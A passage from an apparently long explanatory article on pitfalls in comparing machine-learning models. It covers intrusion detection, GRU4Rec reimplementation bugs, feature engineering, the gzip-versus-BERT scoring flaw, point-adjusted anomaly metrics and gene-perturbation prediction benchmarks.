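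The 0.89 is hard to compare with the other scores because it covers only about 27% of the windows and nine of the 13 classes. The four missing classes include Infiltration, on which no model's F1 averaged more than 0.04, and Bot, on which none averaged more than 0.56. Leaving out hard classes raises the average even if the model does no better on the rest. The Transformer originally averaged 0.775 over 13 classes, which gives a total of 10.08. Subtracting at most 0.04 for Infiltration, 0.56 for Bot and the maximum of 1 for each of the two password-guessing classes leaves at least 7.48, or 0.83 per class. The change of classes accounts for almost half of the rise from 0.775 to 0.89, and possibly more.

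The random forest was not in this test, so its performance on the full windows alone is unknown. By the same arithmetic, its average over the nine classes on all windows was at least 0.82. The result is evidence that the Transformer beats the other sequence models, but not that it beats the forest.

The test also used the random split. A conversation shorter than 20 flows produces only one window, but a long one produces many, and neighbouring windows can share 19 of their 20 flows. Only full windows overlap, so the random split leaks most among them. The grouped split changed the overall scores very little, but a fair test of the Transformer's lead would compare it with the forest on full windows from conversations in neither model's training data.

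### Faulty copies of GRU4Rec

A model can also receive the right data but run on incorrect code. GRU4Rec, a recurrent network that recommends the next item to someone browsing a shop, came out in 2015, was improved in 2017, and became a standard baseline. The official code used Theano, a framework its developers later abandoned, so other people rewrote the model for newer frameworks.

Balázs Hidasi, who co-created GRU4Rec, and Czapp examined six of these rewrites in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (2023). They found that one, in a Microsoft collection, was a different algorithm with the same name. The other five all lacked at least one important feature, and four of them also had serious bugs.

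To separate the two problems, they also ran the official code with the missing features switched off. The table shows results for RetailRocket, one of five shopping datasets. Recall@20 measures how often the item the shopper viewed next was among the model's 20 recommendations. The official code with all its features scored 0.495.

| Rewrite | Official code, same features | Rewrite as downloaded | Rewrite after fixes |
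|---|---|---|---|
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 0.425 | 0.383 | No further fixes |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 0.424 | 0.315 | 0.396 |
| Recpack | 0.424 | 0.244 | 0.287 |
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 0.338 | 0.062 | 0.281 |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 0.331 | 0.044 | 0.339 |

For GRU4REC-pytorch, the missing features took the score from 0.495 to 0.338, and the bugs took it down to 0.062. One bug applied softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights, twice. The first pass gives each item a probability between 0 and 1. The second treats those probabilities as scores, which makes them nearly equal. With 1,000 candidate items, even a model that is completely certain of one item ends up giving it a probability of only

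*e ÷ (e + 999) = 0.0027*

A network trained on these numbers learns very slowly. In the worst case Hidasi and Czapp measured, a rewrite scored more than 99% below the official version.

The losses from missing features may be somewhat overstated, because Hidasi and Czapp chose the settings using the full official version and did not search again for each reduced one. Hidasi also had an interest in GRU4Rec looking good. But anyone can check the bugs in the code, and fixing them recovered much of the loss in several rewrites. The study did not include simple models, but a researcher who compared one with GRU4REC-pytorch could have reported a win over a model that had hardly learned anything.

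The official project has since released checked versions for PyTorch and TensorFlow. On its code page, *GRU4Rec*, the developers advise against unofficial rewrites and say that others they have found since the study are "no better". In *A Reproducible Analysis of Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) wrote their own versions of several models, including GRU4Rec, and trained them all in the same way. GRU4Rec often beat SASRec, a Transformer that many papers had ranked above it, although SASRec led when the models were large. The loss function they used for every model, binary cross-entropy, is not one of the two that GRU4Rec's developers recommend.

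Faulty code affects simple models too. *Revisiting BPR* (2024) studies a much older baseline that represents each user and item by a short list of numbers. In a comparison of four open-source versions, two failed to learn anything meaningful. *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit* (2024) reports different scores for the same nearest-neighbour method in two popular libraries. One library kept only the most similar items when making recommendations and the other did not. Once both did, the scores were nearly identical on all four datasets.

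Bad code also does not explain every win by a simple model in this field. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) cites several studies in which nearest neighbours matched or beat networks like GRU4Rec. Readers need to know which code the researchers ran to judge such a result, but the survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that a number of papers still do not name their framework.

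Podstawski (November 2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, rechecked a benchmark for recommending AI models and datasets on the website Hugging Face. The recheck repaired both the code and the inputs of one method, KGIN, a neural network that uses a graph of facts about the items. A bug in the benchmark's version had stopped part of the network from training. The same number also stood for one item in the file of users' likes and a different one in the graph, so the network was learning from facts about the wrong items. Recall@10 here measures how many of a user's held-out likes appear among ten recommendations.

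| Method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| KGIN, faulty code, original data | 0.0004 |
| KGIN, original authors' code, original data | 0.1169 |
| KGIN, original authors' code, corrected data | 0.1445 |
| EASE | 0.1684 |

EASE is a linear model fitted with a single formula, and it does not use the graph. Beating the faulty version of KGIN would not have shown that EASE was the better model. EASE still scored higher after both repairs, but its lead over KGIN fell from 0.168 to 0.024. It also beat the best of the other graph methods, which reached 0.1619 with corrected data and longer training.

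### Feature engineering

Feature engineering, which means building new columns that make a pattern easier to find, can help a simple model more than a complex one. Suppose a connection is an attack if exactly one of two flags, *a* and *b*, is 1. Logistic regression cannot learn this rule from the two flags because it can only add up their separate effects. With the product *ab* as a third column, it can compute *a + b − 2ab*, which is 1 for every attack and 0 for everything else, so it gets every record right. A small neural network could have learned the rule from the original flags.

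In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) measured how much such work changes rankings. For each of ten competitions on the website Kaggle, they rebuilt one top entrant's data preparation. They tested three kinds of boosted trees and four neural networks, first with the standard preparation that most academic studies use and then with the expert version. They scored each model by its position on the competition's final leaderboard, where 1 is the top.

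With expert preparation, the rankings changed considerably and the gaps between models shrank. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, had been the best on average with standard preparation, but it lost its lead. CatBoost encodes categories by their average labels and combines them automatically, so it already had engineered features that the other models lacked under standard preparation.

Two insurance competitions show how much the encoding of categories alone can matter.

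| Competition and encoding | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Seguro, default encoding | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Porto Seguro, one-hot | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| BNP Paribas Cardif, default encoding | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| BNP Paribas Cardif, target encoding | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the BNP Paribas Cardif competition, CatBoost appeared far better than XGBoost until XGBoost received target-encoded categories. The two competitions needed different encodings, so no single pipeline would have been fair in both.

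Leaderboard positions exaggerate small differences, because hundreds of entrants may have almost the same score. Tschalzev and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so the swap between XGBoost and CatBoost in the Porto Seguro competition could be chance. The main pattern is more reliable, because expert features gave every model they tested its largest average improvement, including the neural networks.

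### When sensitivity to preparation is a real weakness

A model that fails when its inputs are slightly wrong is arguably a worse model, because real data pipelines contain mistakes and few teams have a Kaggle expert. On this view, the forest's win on CIC-IDS2017 was fair because it worked under every kind of padding, and CatBoost's lead was fair because it needed less help.

The argument is sound when the same difficulty will arise in use. If most conversations on a network are short, a detector has to handle short conversations, and a good score on full windows doesn't show that it can. If a team has one afternoon to build a model, a comparison that uses standard preparation is the right one for them. Tschalzev and colleagues accept that such comparisons suit people who want a model to work without manual effort.

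A poor result is weaker evidence against a model when the fault that caused it is easy to fix. Standardising the inputs takes a line or two of code, and nobody would knowingly deploy a recommender that applies softmax twice. Such faults reflect how careful the person running the comparison was, and a more careful person would get a different ranking.

The padding on CIC-IDS2017 falls between the two. A live detector has a count of the flows in a conversation so far, so it could repeat the last flow as the experiment did. In that case the Transformer's 0.775 might be closer to its performance in use than its 0.549. But the experiment gave each short conversation a single window containing all its flows, whereas a live detector would have to judge the conversation after each flow from the second onward, before it is clear whether more flows will follow. Scoring both models after every new flow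 would show whether the repeated flow is a usable signal or an accident of how the windows were cut.

Researchers can assess accuracy separately from ease of preparation by running each model twice, once with the shared preparation and once with the preparation that suits it best, and reporting how much work the second took. If the simple model wins both times, the shared preparation was not the reason. If it wins only with the shared preparation, its advantage is that it needs less preparation, which can be a good reason to choose it but doesn't show that it is more accurate.

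## Read the code that computes the score

Even when every model gets clean data in the right form, the code that computes the score can still rank the wrong model first. The best-known case involves gzip, a file-compression program. *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that gzip combined with nearest neighbours beat BERT on five datasets. BERT is a transformer with 109 million parameters, pretrained on a large amount of English text. The gzip method has no trained parameters, and its core fits in 14 lines of Python.

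Four of the datasets contain news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Swahili and Chinese written in Latin letters, and the fifth contains short Filipino texts. Jiang and colleagues chose them because they differ from the text BERT was trained on.

### Comparing texts by compressing them

Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier appearance. If two texts share many strings, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. The normalised compression distance turns this into a number. It uses three compressed lengths, one for each text separately and one for the two texts joined together:

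*distance = (joined length − smaller separate length) ÷ larger separate length*

Suppose text A is about a tiny flying robot from Japan and compresses to 80 bytes. Text B, another report on the robot, and text C, about a swimmer's gold medal, compress to 70 bytes each. A and B both contain "Japan", "flying" and "robot", so together they take only 110 bytes, while A and C take 135. The distances are

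*A to B: (110 − 70) ÷ 80 = 0.50*

*A to C: (135 − 70) ÷ 80 = 0.81*

A is closer to B, so nearest neighbours would give A the same label as B.

### A tie rule that used the answer

Nearest neighbours often takes a vote among the *k* closest training records. Jiang and colleagues set *k* to 2, which is an odd choice because two neighbours either agree or tie. If they agree, the prediction is the same as with *k* = 1. If they tie, the prediction depends on the tie-breaking rule, and it is still the same as with *k* = 1 if the closer neighbour wins.

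Their scoring program worked like this:

```
tied    = labels with the most votes among the 2 nearest texts
correct = true label is in tied
```

When the two neighbours had different labels, the program counted the prediction as correct if either label was right, in effect using the true label to break the tie.

Suppose that out of 100 test texts, 70 have two neighbours with the right label, 10 have none, and 20 have one right and one wrong. The program counts the 20 ties as correct and reports 90% accuracy. A classifier that broke ties by tossing a coin would get 70 + 20 ÷ 2 = 80 right on average, which would put it behind a rival with 85% accuracy that the reported score beats.

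The 14 lines printed in the paper do not have this fault. They pick a single label for each text, so a reader who checked only those lines would have found no problem with the tie rule. The same scores for gzip and BERT had already appeared in a December 2022 preprint, *Less is More*. In July 2023, when the published paper was attracting wide attention, Ken Schutte read the full program and described the fault in a blog post, *Bad numbers in the "gzip beats BERT" paper?*

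### The corrected scores

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the results in two ways. One breaks ties at random. Its expected accuracy is the average of two scores, an optimistic one (*O*) that counts every tie containing the right label as correct, and a pessimistic one (*P*) that counts all such ties as wrong:

*expected accuracy = (O + P) ÷ 2*

In the example above, this is (90 + 70) ÷ 2 = 80. The other correction breaks ties in favour of the closer neighbour. The corrected figure for SogouNews, the Chinese dataset, comes from a separate version of the program that Schutte published, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*. The BERT scores are the original ones from Jiang and colleagues.

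| Dataset | BERT | Gzip, as published | Gzip, random ties | Gzip, closer neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinyarwandaNews | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| KirundiNews | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.858 |
| SwahiliNews | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| SogouNews | 0.952 | 0.975 | Not reported | 0.951 |
| DengueFilipino | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.999 |

BERT leads on the first four datasets under either correction. (DengueFilipino has a separate fault, described below.) The last column is the fairer test of gzip, because anyone using the method would know which neighbour was closer and would have no reason to pick one at random.

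By that measure, some of BERT's leads are tiny, at about 13 of 4,254 test articles on KinyarwandaNews and about 19 of 923 on KirundiNews. Chance could explain either lead. On SwahiliNews the lead is about 345 of 7,338, which is too many for chance. The correction therefore removes gzip's win on all four datasets, but shows BERT to be clearly better on only one.

### Copies in the test data

The DengueFilipino test set was the same as the training set. Jiang and colleagues list 500 test texts, but Schutte's program loaded 4,015, all of them also in the training data. A bug in the script that downloads the dataset from Hugging Face caused this. In *Test data split maybe wrong?*, a user called selfhwa passed on a report of the problem from the gzip project's code page, and the site's maintainers confirmed and fixed the bug.

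This explains the strange scores in the table. Each test text's closest neighbour was its own copy, so taking the closer neighbour gave 99.9% accuracy. The second neighbour was usually a different text, often with a different label, so choosing between the two at random lowered the accuracy to 85.1%. BERT also had the test texts in its training data, so its 0.979 is no more meaningful than these scores.

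Schutte also searched the other datasets for exact copies. In KirundiNews, 631 of the 698 distinct test texts (90.4%) were also in the training data. The share was 23.8% in KinyarwandaNews, 0.5% in SwahiliNews and zero in SogouNews.

With so many copies, nearest neighbours should have scored higher than 0.858 on KirundiNews, which suggests that some identical articles had different labels. The copies still seem to have helped. Based on Opitz's figures, the closer neighbour was right in about 76% of the KirundiNews ties that contained the right label, compared with about 55% on SwahiliNews, where copies were rare. So even with the tie correction, the KirundiNews scores don't show how well either model would do on new Kirundi articles.

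### The authors' explanation

According to an appendix to the paper, Jiang and colleagues used *k* = 2 for all their nearest-neighbour methods and reported the "maximum possible accuracy" for each. On this account, they chose the tie rule deliberately and applied it equally to gzip and its closest rivals. The rule did not apply to BERT, which gives one answer per text, so it still biased the paper's headline comparison.

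The paper's own results also cast doubt on whether every nearest-neighbour method got the same treatment. One of them compared texts only by their length, which says almost nothing about their topic. If two neighbours have random labels and there are *c* equally common classes, the chance that at least one label is right is

*1 − (1 − 1/c)²*

The length method's results on AG News and YahooAnswers look like ordinary scoring. AG News, an English dataset, has four equal classes, so the lenient rule should give even a useless method about 44%. The length method scored 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from a single guess. On YahooAnswers, which has ten classes, the lenient rule should give 19%, but the method scored 10.5%.

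The appendix also discloses a bias in BERT's favour. Jiang and colleagues chose the neural networks' settings using the test data, which they acknowledge overestimates those networks' accuracy. If they had tried ten equally good settings, picking the one with the highest test score would have raised measured accuracy by at most about 0.009 on KinyarwandaNews and 0.005 on SwahiliNews. That is enough to account for BERT's corrected lead on KinyarwandaNews but not on SwahiliNews.

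### What survived the correction

Jiang and colleagues also claimed that gzip did especially well with very little training data. The next table shows accuracy with five training examples per class. In the corrected gzip figures, ties go to the closer neighbour.

| Dataset | BERT | Gzip, as published | Gzip, corrected | Trained bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinyarwandaNews | 0.240 | 0.458 | 0.340 | 0.461 |
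| KirundiNews | 0.386 | 0.541 | 0.350 | 0.596 |
| SwahiliNews | 0.396 | 0.627 | 0.426 | 0.639 |

Corrected gzip still beats BERT on KinyarwandaNews and SwahiliNews, but not on KirundiNews. Its 0.030 lead on SwahiliNews is well within the uncertainty of BERT's score, which varied greatly between runs. A version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages, including Swahili, scored 0.558 on SwahiliNews. Gzip's advantage also depends on BERT not having been pretrained on the language. With five examples per class on the English AG News, BERT scored 0.803 and corrected gzip scored 0.374.

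The bag-of-words scores in the last column are better evidence for simple models than the gzip scores. A bag-of-words model counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Opitz gave less weight to words that occur in many texts and fitted a linear classifier to the weighted counts. With the full training data, this model scored 0.889 on KinyarwandaNews, against 0.838 for BERT, and 0.899 on SwahiliNews, against 0.897 for BERT. Averaged over seven datasets, four of them in English, it scored 0.878 and BERT scored 0.881.

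Jiang and colleagues included a similar word-count model in their comparison on seven other datasets but left it out for these five. With it, gzip's published score of 0.891 on KinyarwandaNews would have looked much less remarkable. They also cite earlier work in which a BERT-style model pretrained on Kinyarwanda scored 0.883, although its set-up may have differed. The simple model may therefore beat even a network pretrained on the language, unless the copies in the test data explain its lead.

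Opitz also tested whether compression itself was useful. He replaced the compression distance with the share of distinct words that two texts do not have in common, and kept the rest of the nearest-neighbour method. With random tie-breaking, the word-based distance beat gzip on five of seven datasets, and its average over all seven was 1.4 points higher. With 100 examples per class, it classified the test data of DBpedia, a large English dataset, in about five minutes, while gzip took almost 16 hours.

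Researchers have since tried gzip with nearest neighbours on other tasks. In detecting text written by ChatGPT, it often beat logistic regression, boosted trees and a recurrent network when there were few examples to compare against, but its predictions were slow. The method can be a reasonable baseline when training data are scarce, but the claim that it was more accurate than BERT on all five datasets was wrong.

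### Testing a scorer

A good first check is to save each model's predictions and recompute the score with a separate, standard function. This catches many mistakes, such as dividing by the wrong total or scoring the wrong file. It would have missed this one, because when a tie included the right label, the gzip program also saved that label as its prediction. Recomputing accuracy from the saved predictions would have given the same 0.905 on KirundiNews.

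Saving the model's raw output is safer than saving only its final answers. Schutte's program stores the 100 nearest neighbours of every test text, so anyone can recompute the score with a different *k* or tie rule. On AG News, breaking ties in favour of the closer neighbour gives 0.876 with one neighbour and 0.891 with three, while the published method gives 0.937 with two. A score that jumps at a single setting, where the extra neighbour adds no usable information, is a reason to read the code.

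Another useful test is to score artificial predictions whose correct accuracy is known. If a model always answers "sports" and a quarter of the texts are about sports, its accuracy should be 25%. The gzip scorer would have passed this test, because neighbours that all have the same label never tie. Random distances would have exposed the fault, because they should give about 25% accuracy on AG News and the faulty program would have reported about 44%.

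The most direct protection is to keep the test labels out of the code that makes predictions:

```
predictions = predict(training texts, training labels, test texts)
score       = accuracy(predictions, test labels)
```

If the existing code mixes prediction and scoring, a researcher can fix the random seed and run it twice, shuffling the test labels before the second run. This should change the score but not the predictions. In the gzip program, many predictions would have changed, proving that the program was using the test labels to make them.

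Finally, every model should be scored by the same function, which should accept only one answer per record. If the intended use allows two answers, such as a tool that suggests two categories for an editor to choose between, every model should get two. BERT gives each class a probability, so its two most likely classes are easy to extract, and they would include the right answer more often than its first choice alone.

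## Choose a metric that a trivial prediction cannot win

A bug-free scoring program can still rank the wrong model first, because some metrics give high scores to predictions that contain no information. The simplest example is the switched-off detector that was 98% accurate when attacks were rare. Two other cases have affected whole fields. Random alarms outscored deep networks at detecting attacks on industrial plants. In cell biology, predicting the average also beat deep networks, and researchers still disagree about whether the metrics or the networks explain this result.

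### One alarm per attack

The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) dataset contains readings from 51 sensors in a small-scale treatment plant. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 41 attacks. Researchers usually train a detector on the normal days alone to reconstruct or forecast the readings. The detector's error at each time step is its anomaly score, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

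An attack can last hundreds of time steps, but an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating, so in 2018 researchers introduced a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any step of an attack, the rule counts every step of that attack as detected. It still counts false alarms one step at a time.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, including ten attacks of 100 steps each, and a program raises alarms at random on 5% of steps. The chance that it raises at least one alarm during an attack is

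*1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%*

Compare it with a careful detector that finds six of the ten attacks from start to finish and never raises a false alarm.

| Detector | Attack steps detected | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no adjustment | 50 | 450 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Random, point-adjusted | 994 | 450 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Careful, with or without adjustment | 600 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

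The random program ranks first under point adjustment, and longer attacks raise its score further. With two attacks of 500 steps each and alarms on 1% of steps, its adjusted F1 is 0.95.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) found the same effect on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. With point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, a similar dataset from a water distribution system. The best of seven deep detectors, GDN, which learns a graph of how the sensors are related, reached 0.935 and 0.855. Without adjustment, the F1 of random scores fell to 0.216 and 0.109. On a dataset of server measurements, where anomalies last only 90 steps on average, three of the deep detectors beat random scoring even with the adjustment.

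Kim and colleagues also tried an untrained network with random weights. Its outputs are close to zero, so its error is roughly the size of the readings, which many attacks push unusually high. Without point adjustment, this network scored 0.789 on SWaT, close to GDN's 0.81. Using the size of the readings as the anomaly score gave 0.781. GDN beat both baselines on four of five datasets, but most of the other detectors did not. Some of the deep detectors' scores came from their original papers and others from reruns, so small differences mean little.

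### A simple detector that point adjustment hid

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which a set of measurements vary together. A PCA detector rebuilds each set of readings from those directions alone and uses the error as its anomaly score. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared this detector with published deep networks. The table shows their F1 scores on SWaT and on a version of WADI with 112 sensors.

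| Detector | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, standard | WADI, adjusted | WADI, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.907 | 0.101 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.817 | 0.503 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.571 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.655 |

At least one deep network beats PCA on each dataset with point adjustment, but PCA comes first on both with standard F1. The same happened on the full version of WADI and on the server data. Point adjustment therefore rewarded random guessing and also hid the fact that a simple model worked better than the deep networks.

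PCA's lead on WADI is more convincing than its lead on SWaT. Sarfraz and colleagues chose each method's threshold using the test data and reported its best result among several ways of normalising the errors. On SWaT, PCA scored 0.833 with one normalisation but 0.756 with the one that gave GDN its 0.810. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was slightly higher for GDN on SWaT (0.762 against 0.744). On WADI, PCA was ahead by that measure too.

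Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a linear model to imitate each network's outputs. On SWaT, the imitation of TranAD, a transformer, had an F1 of 0.800, against 0.799 for the original. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808, against 0.810. The networks were apparently separating attacks from normal operation almost linearly on these datasets. This could be a limit of the networks, or the datasets may contain few attacks that require more than a linear separation.

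### What happens under stricter metrics

Several metrics still give credit for partial detection but make it harder to earn. Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting an attack only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of its steps. With a minimum of 20%, the random program in the example would gain almost nothing, because it flags about 5% of each attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score when one warning per attack is enough. This score combines recall measured by attack with precision measured by time step. The random program has a recall of 0.99 but a precision of 0.10, so it scores only 0.18.

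Another replacement, VUS-PR, averages the area under the precision-recall curve over a range of tolerances for alarms slightly before or after an attack. VUS-ROC does the same with the ROC curve. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested these and other metrics on 250 recordings with one anomaly each, and counted how often detectors with no skill, such as random scores, reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. The table also includes affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly.

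| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All three metrics can usually identify a detector with no skill from a single run. If someone runs it many times and reports the best result, only VUS-PR still identifies it. When a recording has a single anomaly, a random detector's ROC score varies widely around 0.5, so one of many runs is likely to score high. Its precision stays near the share of anomalous steps, typically 0.34% in these recordings, so repeated runs help little. VUS-PR was less reliable on one of Lyu's other benchmarks when there were many runs.

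Under VUS-PR, large networks have often scored poorly, but the simplest methods have not always won. On a benchmark of multi-sensor recordings, *PaAno+* (2026) lists 0.12 for Anomaly Transformer, 0.29 for two linear models and 0.41 for KAN-AD, a deep network. On single-sensor recordings, *PaAno* (2026) reports that a small trained network came first, ahead of a version of PCA. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 0.440 for a method that compares stretches of a recording, slightly ahead of the same version of PCA at 0.423. On a third benchmark, PCA was the best of 24 methods at 0.329 until *CRAFTIIF* (2026) introduced a method built on random trees that scored 0.463. The developers of each new method ran these comparisons themselves, so the small leads need independent checks.

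Many older published scores include point adjustment, so they cannot be copied directly into such a table. A better approach, described in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), is to recompute the older networks' scores under the new metric. An October 2026 review, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, notes that the field still has no universally accepted standard.

### Predicting how cells respond to a gene change

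Biologists can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to switch a gene off or turn it up, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. Testing every gene, let alone every pair, would be very expensive, so several groups have trained deep networks to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. Some are foundation models, large networks pretrained on data from millions of cells.

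Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with four simple baselines:

- **No change** predicts the activity seen in control cells, in which no gene was altered.
- **Additive** predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding their separate effects.
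- **Mean** predicts the average of all the altered cells in the training data, whichever gene is involved.
- **Linear** describes each gene by ten numbers and fits a table of weights that links the altered gene to the measured ones.

For example, if a measured gene has an activity of 5 in control cells, 7 after a change to gene X and 6 after a change to gene Y, the additive baseline predicts 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 after both changes.

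In the first test, the models trained on 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of 62 other pairs. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no pairs in training. In the second test, the models predicted the effects of changing genes that were not changed in the training data. Five of the networks could make such predictions, and none consistently beat the mean or linear baseline. The best method was a linear model that represented the changed genes using data from similar experiments on another type of cell.

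Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took care not to disadvantage the networks. They asked the developers to review the code, and when one team's correction made its model perform worse, they kept the original version. They also let one model use information that might have leaked from the test data. But the study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and used the kinds of metrics that critics soon challenged.

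### Why the average scores well

Many gene changes put cells under stress, and stressed cells resemble one another. In one dataset that *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) examined, 46% of altered cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. A model can learn this general difference without learning what any particular gene does.

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversity by Design* that two common metrics reward trivial predictions. One is the correlation between predicted and actual changes from control cells. If every experiment shares a large shift away from the controls, the mean baseline predicts that shift and gets a high correlation. The other is mean squared error, which weights every gene equally. Changing one gene usually affects few others, so small random errors on thousands of unaffected genes can outweigh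 a correct prediction for the few that respond.

The following invented example has three measured genes. Gene A rises in every experiment because of stress, and gene C falls only in this one. The "repeat" comes from a second batch of cells with the same gene change, so it shows the real effect with some measurement noise.

| Prediction | A | B | C | Correlation of changes from control | Mean squared error | Weighted error |
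|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True result | 7.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Control cells | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | Undefined | 3.55 | 0.99 |
| Mean of altered cells | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Repeat | 7.8 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Model | 7.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The mean baseline scores better than both the model and the repeat on correlation and mean squared error, even though it misses the fall in gene C entirely.

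Weighted error multiplies each gene's squared error by a weight *w* and adds the results:

*weighted error = Σ w × (true − predicted)²*

Mejia and colleagues base each gene's weight on a t-score, which is the difference between the gene's activity in this experiment and its activity in all the other altered cells, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. If the uncertainty is 0.2 for every gene in the example, the absolute t-scores are 0, 1 and 5. Rescaling them from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.2 and 1, and squaring gives 0, 0.04 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0, 0.04 and 0.96. Almost all the weight falls on gene C, so the model now beats the mean baseline easily.

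### Positive and negative controls for a metric

Researchers can test a metric on predictions that should score badly or well, just as they test a laboratory instrument on samples with known results. A negative control is a prediction that contains no specific information, such as the mean baseline. A positive control is a prediction that should do well, such as a repeat of the experiment. Mejia and colleagues get a repeat without running a new experiment by randomly splitting the cells from each experiment in half and using one half to predict the other.

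A metric that ranks the negative control above the positive one is unfit for the comparison, whichever model it favours. This happened in one large real dataset, where each half contained only 32 cells and its averages were noisy. As a result, the repeat had a worse mean squared error than both the mean baseline and the control cells, although it ranked first when the error was weighted.

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, put a number on this, which they call the dynamic range fraction. In its simplest form, such a fraction measures how far the positive control gets from the negative control towards a perfect score. For an error that is 0 when the prediction is perfect, this is

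*(negative control's error − positive control's error) ÷ negative control's error*

In the example, the fraction is (0.96 − 0.03) ÷ 0.96 = 0.97 for weighted error and (0.35 − 0.38) ÷ 0.35, or about −0.1, for mean squared error. A metric can clearly distinguish good predictions from trivial ones when this fraction is near 1, but not when it is near or below 0.

Miller and colleagues checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets. Mean squared error and the correlation of changes from control were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently well calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep networks beat the mean, control and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline too.

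### Evidence that simple methods still win

The criticism of the metrics explains the mean baseline's success better than the additive baseline's. The additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair of genes, so it isn't just predicting an average. A shared stress response can even make its predictions less accurate. If each change alone raises a gene's activity by 3 through stress, the additive baseline predicts a rise of 6 for the pair, although the true rise may be about 3.

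Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used a metric on which the additive baseline cannot do well. They looked for measured genes whose response to a pair of perturbations differed from the sum of the separate effects. The additive baseline always predicts that sum, so it never predicts a difference. None of the seven networks was better at finding these genes than the no-change baseline.

Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, tested GEARS, a network that uses a graph of relationships between genes, on 509 single-gene changes absent from its training data. The correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was 0.977, but most genes barely respond, so predicting no change would also give a high correlation. The correlation between predicted and actual changes from control was 0.076 for GEARS and 0.267 for the mean baseline. Retraining GEARS to predict these changes raised its correlation to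 0.179, still below the baseline. Mejia and colleagues criticise this correlation of changes, among other metrics, for favouring the mean. The retrained network beat the baseline at predicting whether each gene's activity would rise or fall, with 68% correct against 57%.

*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a related task, predicting how an unfamiliar cell type or species will respond to a known treatment. Its method adjusts the average response of the other groups to suit the new one, giving more weight to groups with similar control cells. On four datasets taken together, this method significantly outperformed the deep network scGen on eight of nine measures. The measures included accuracy on the 100 most responsive genes and how well the predictions matched the whole range of cells,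 so the result does not depend on giving every gene equal weight.

Their method is simple but not trivial. On the first dataset, adding the same average change to every cell type explained 81% of the variation among the most responsive genes. Scaling that change for each cell type raised the figure to 87%, about the same as scGen. The researchers used this dataset to design the method, so the other three are better evidence that it works elsewhere.

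### One drug-response assay, two rankings

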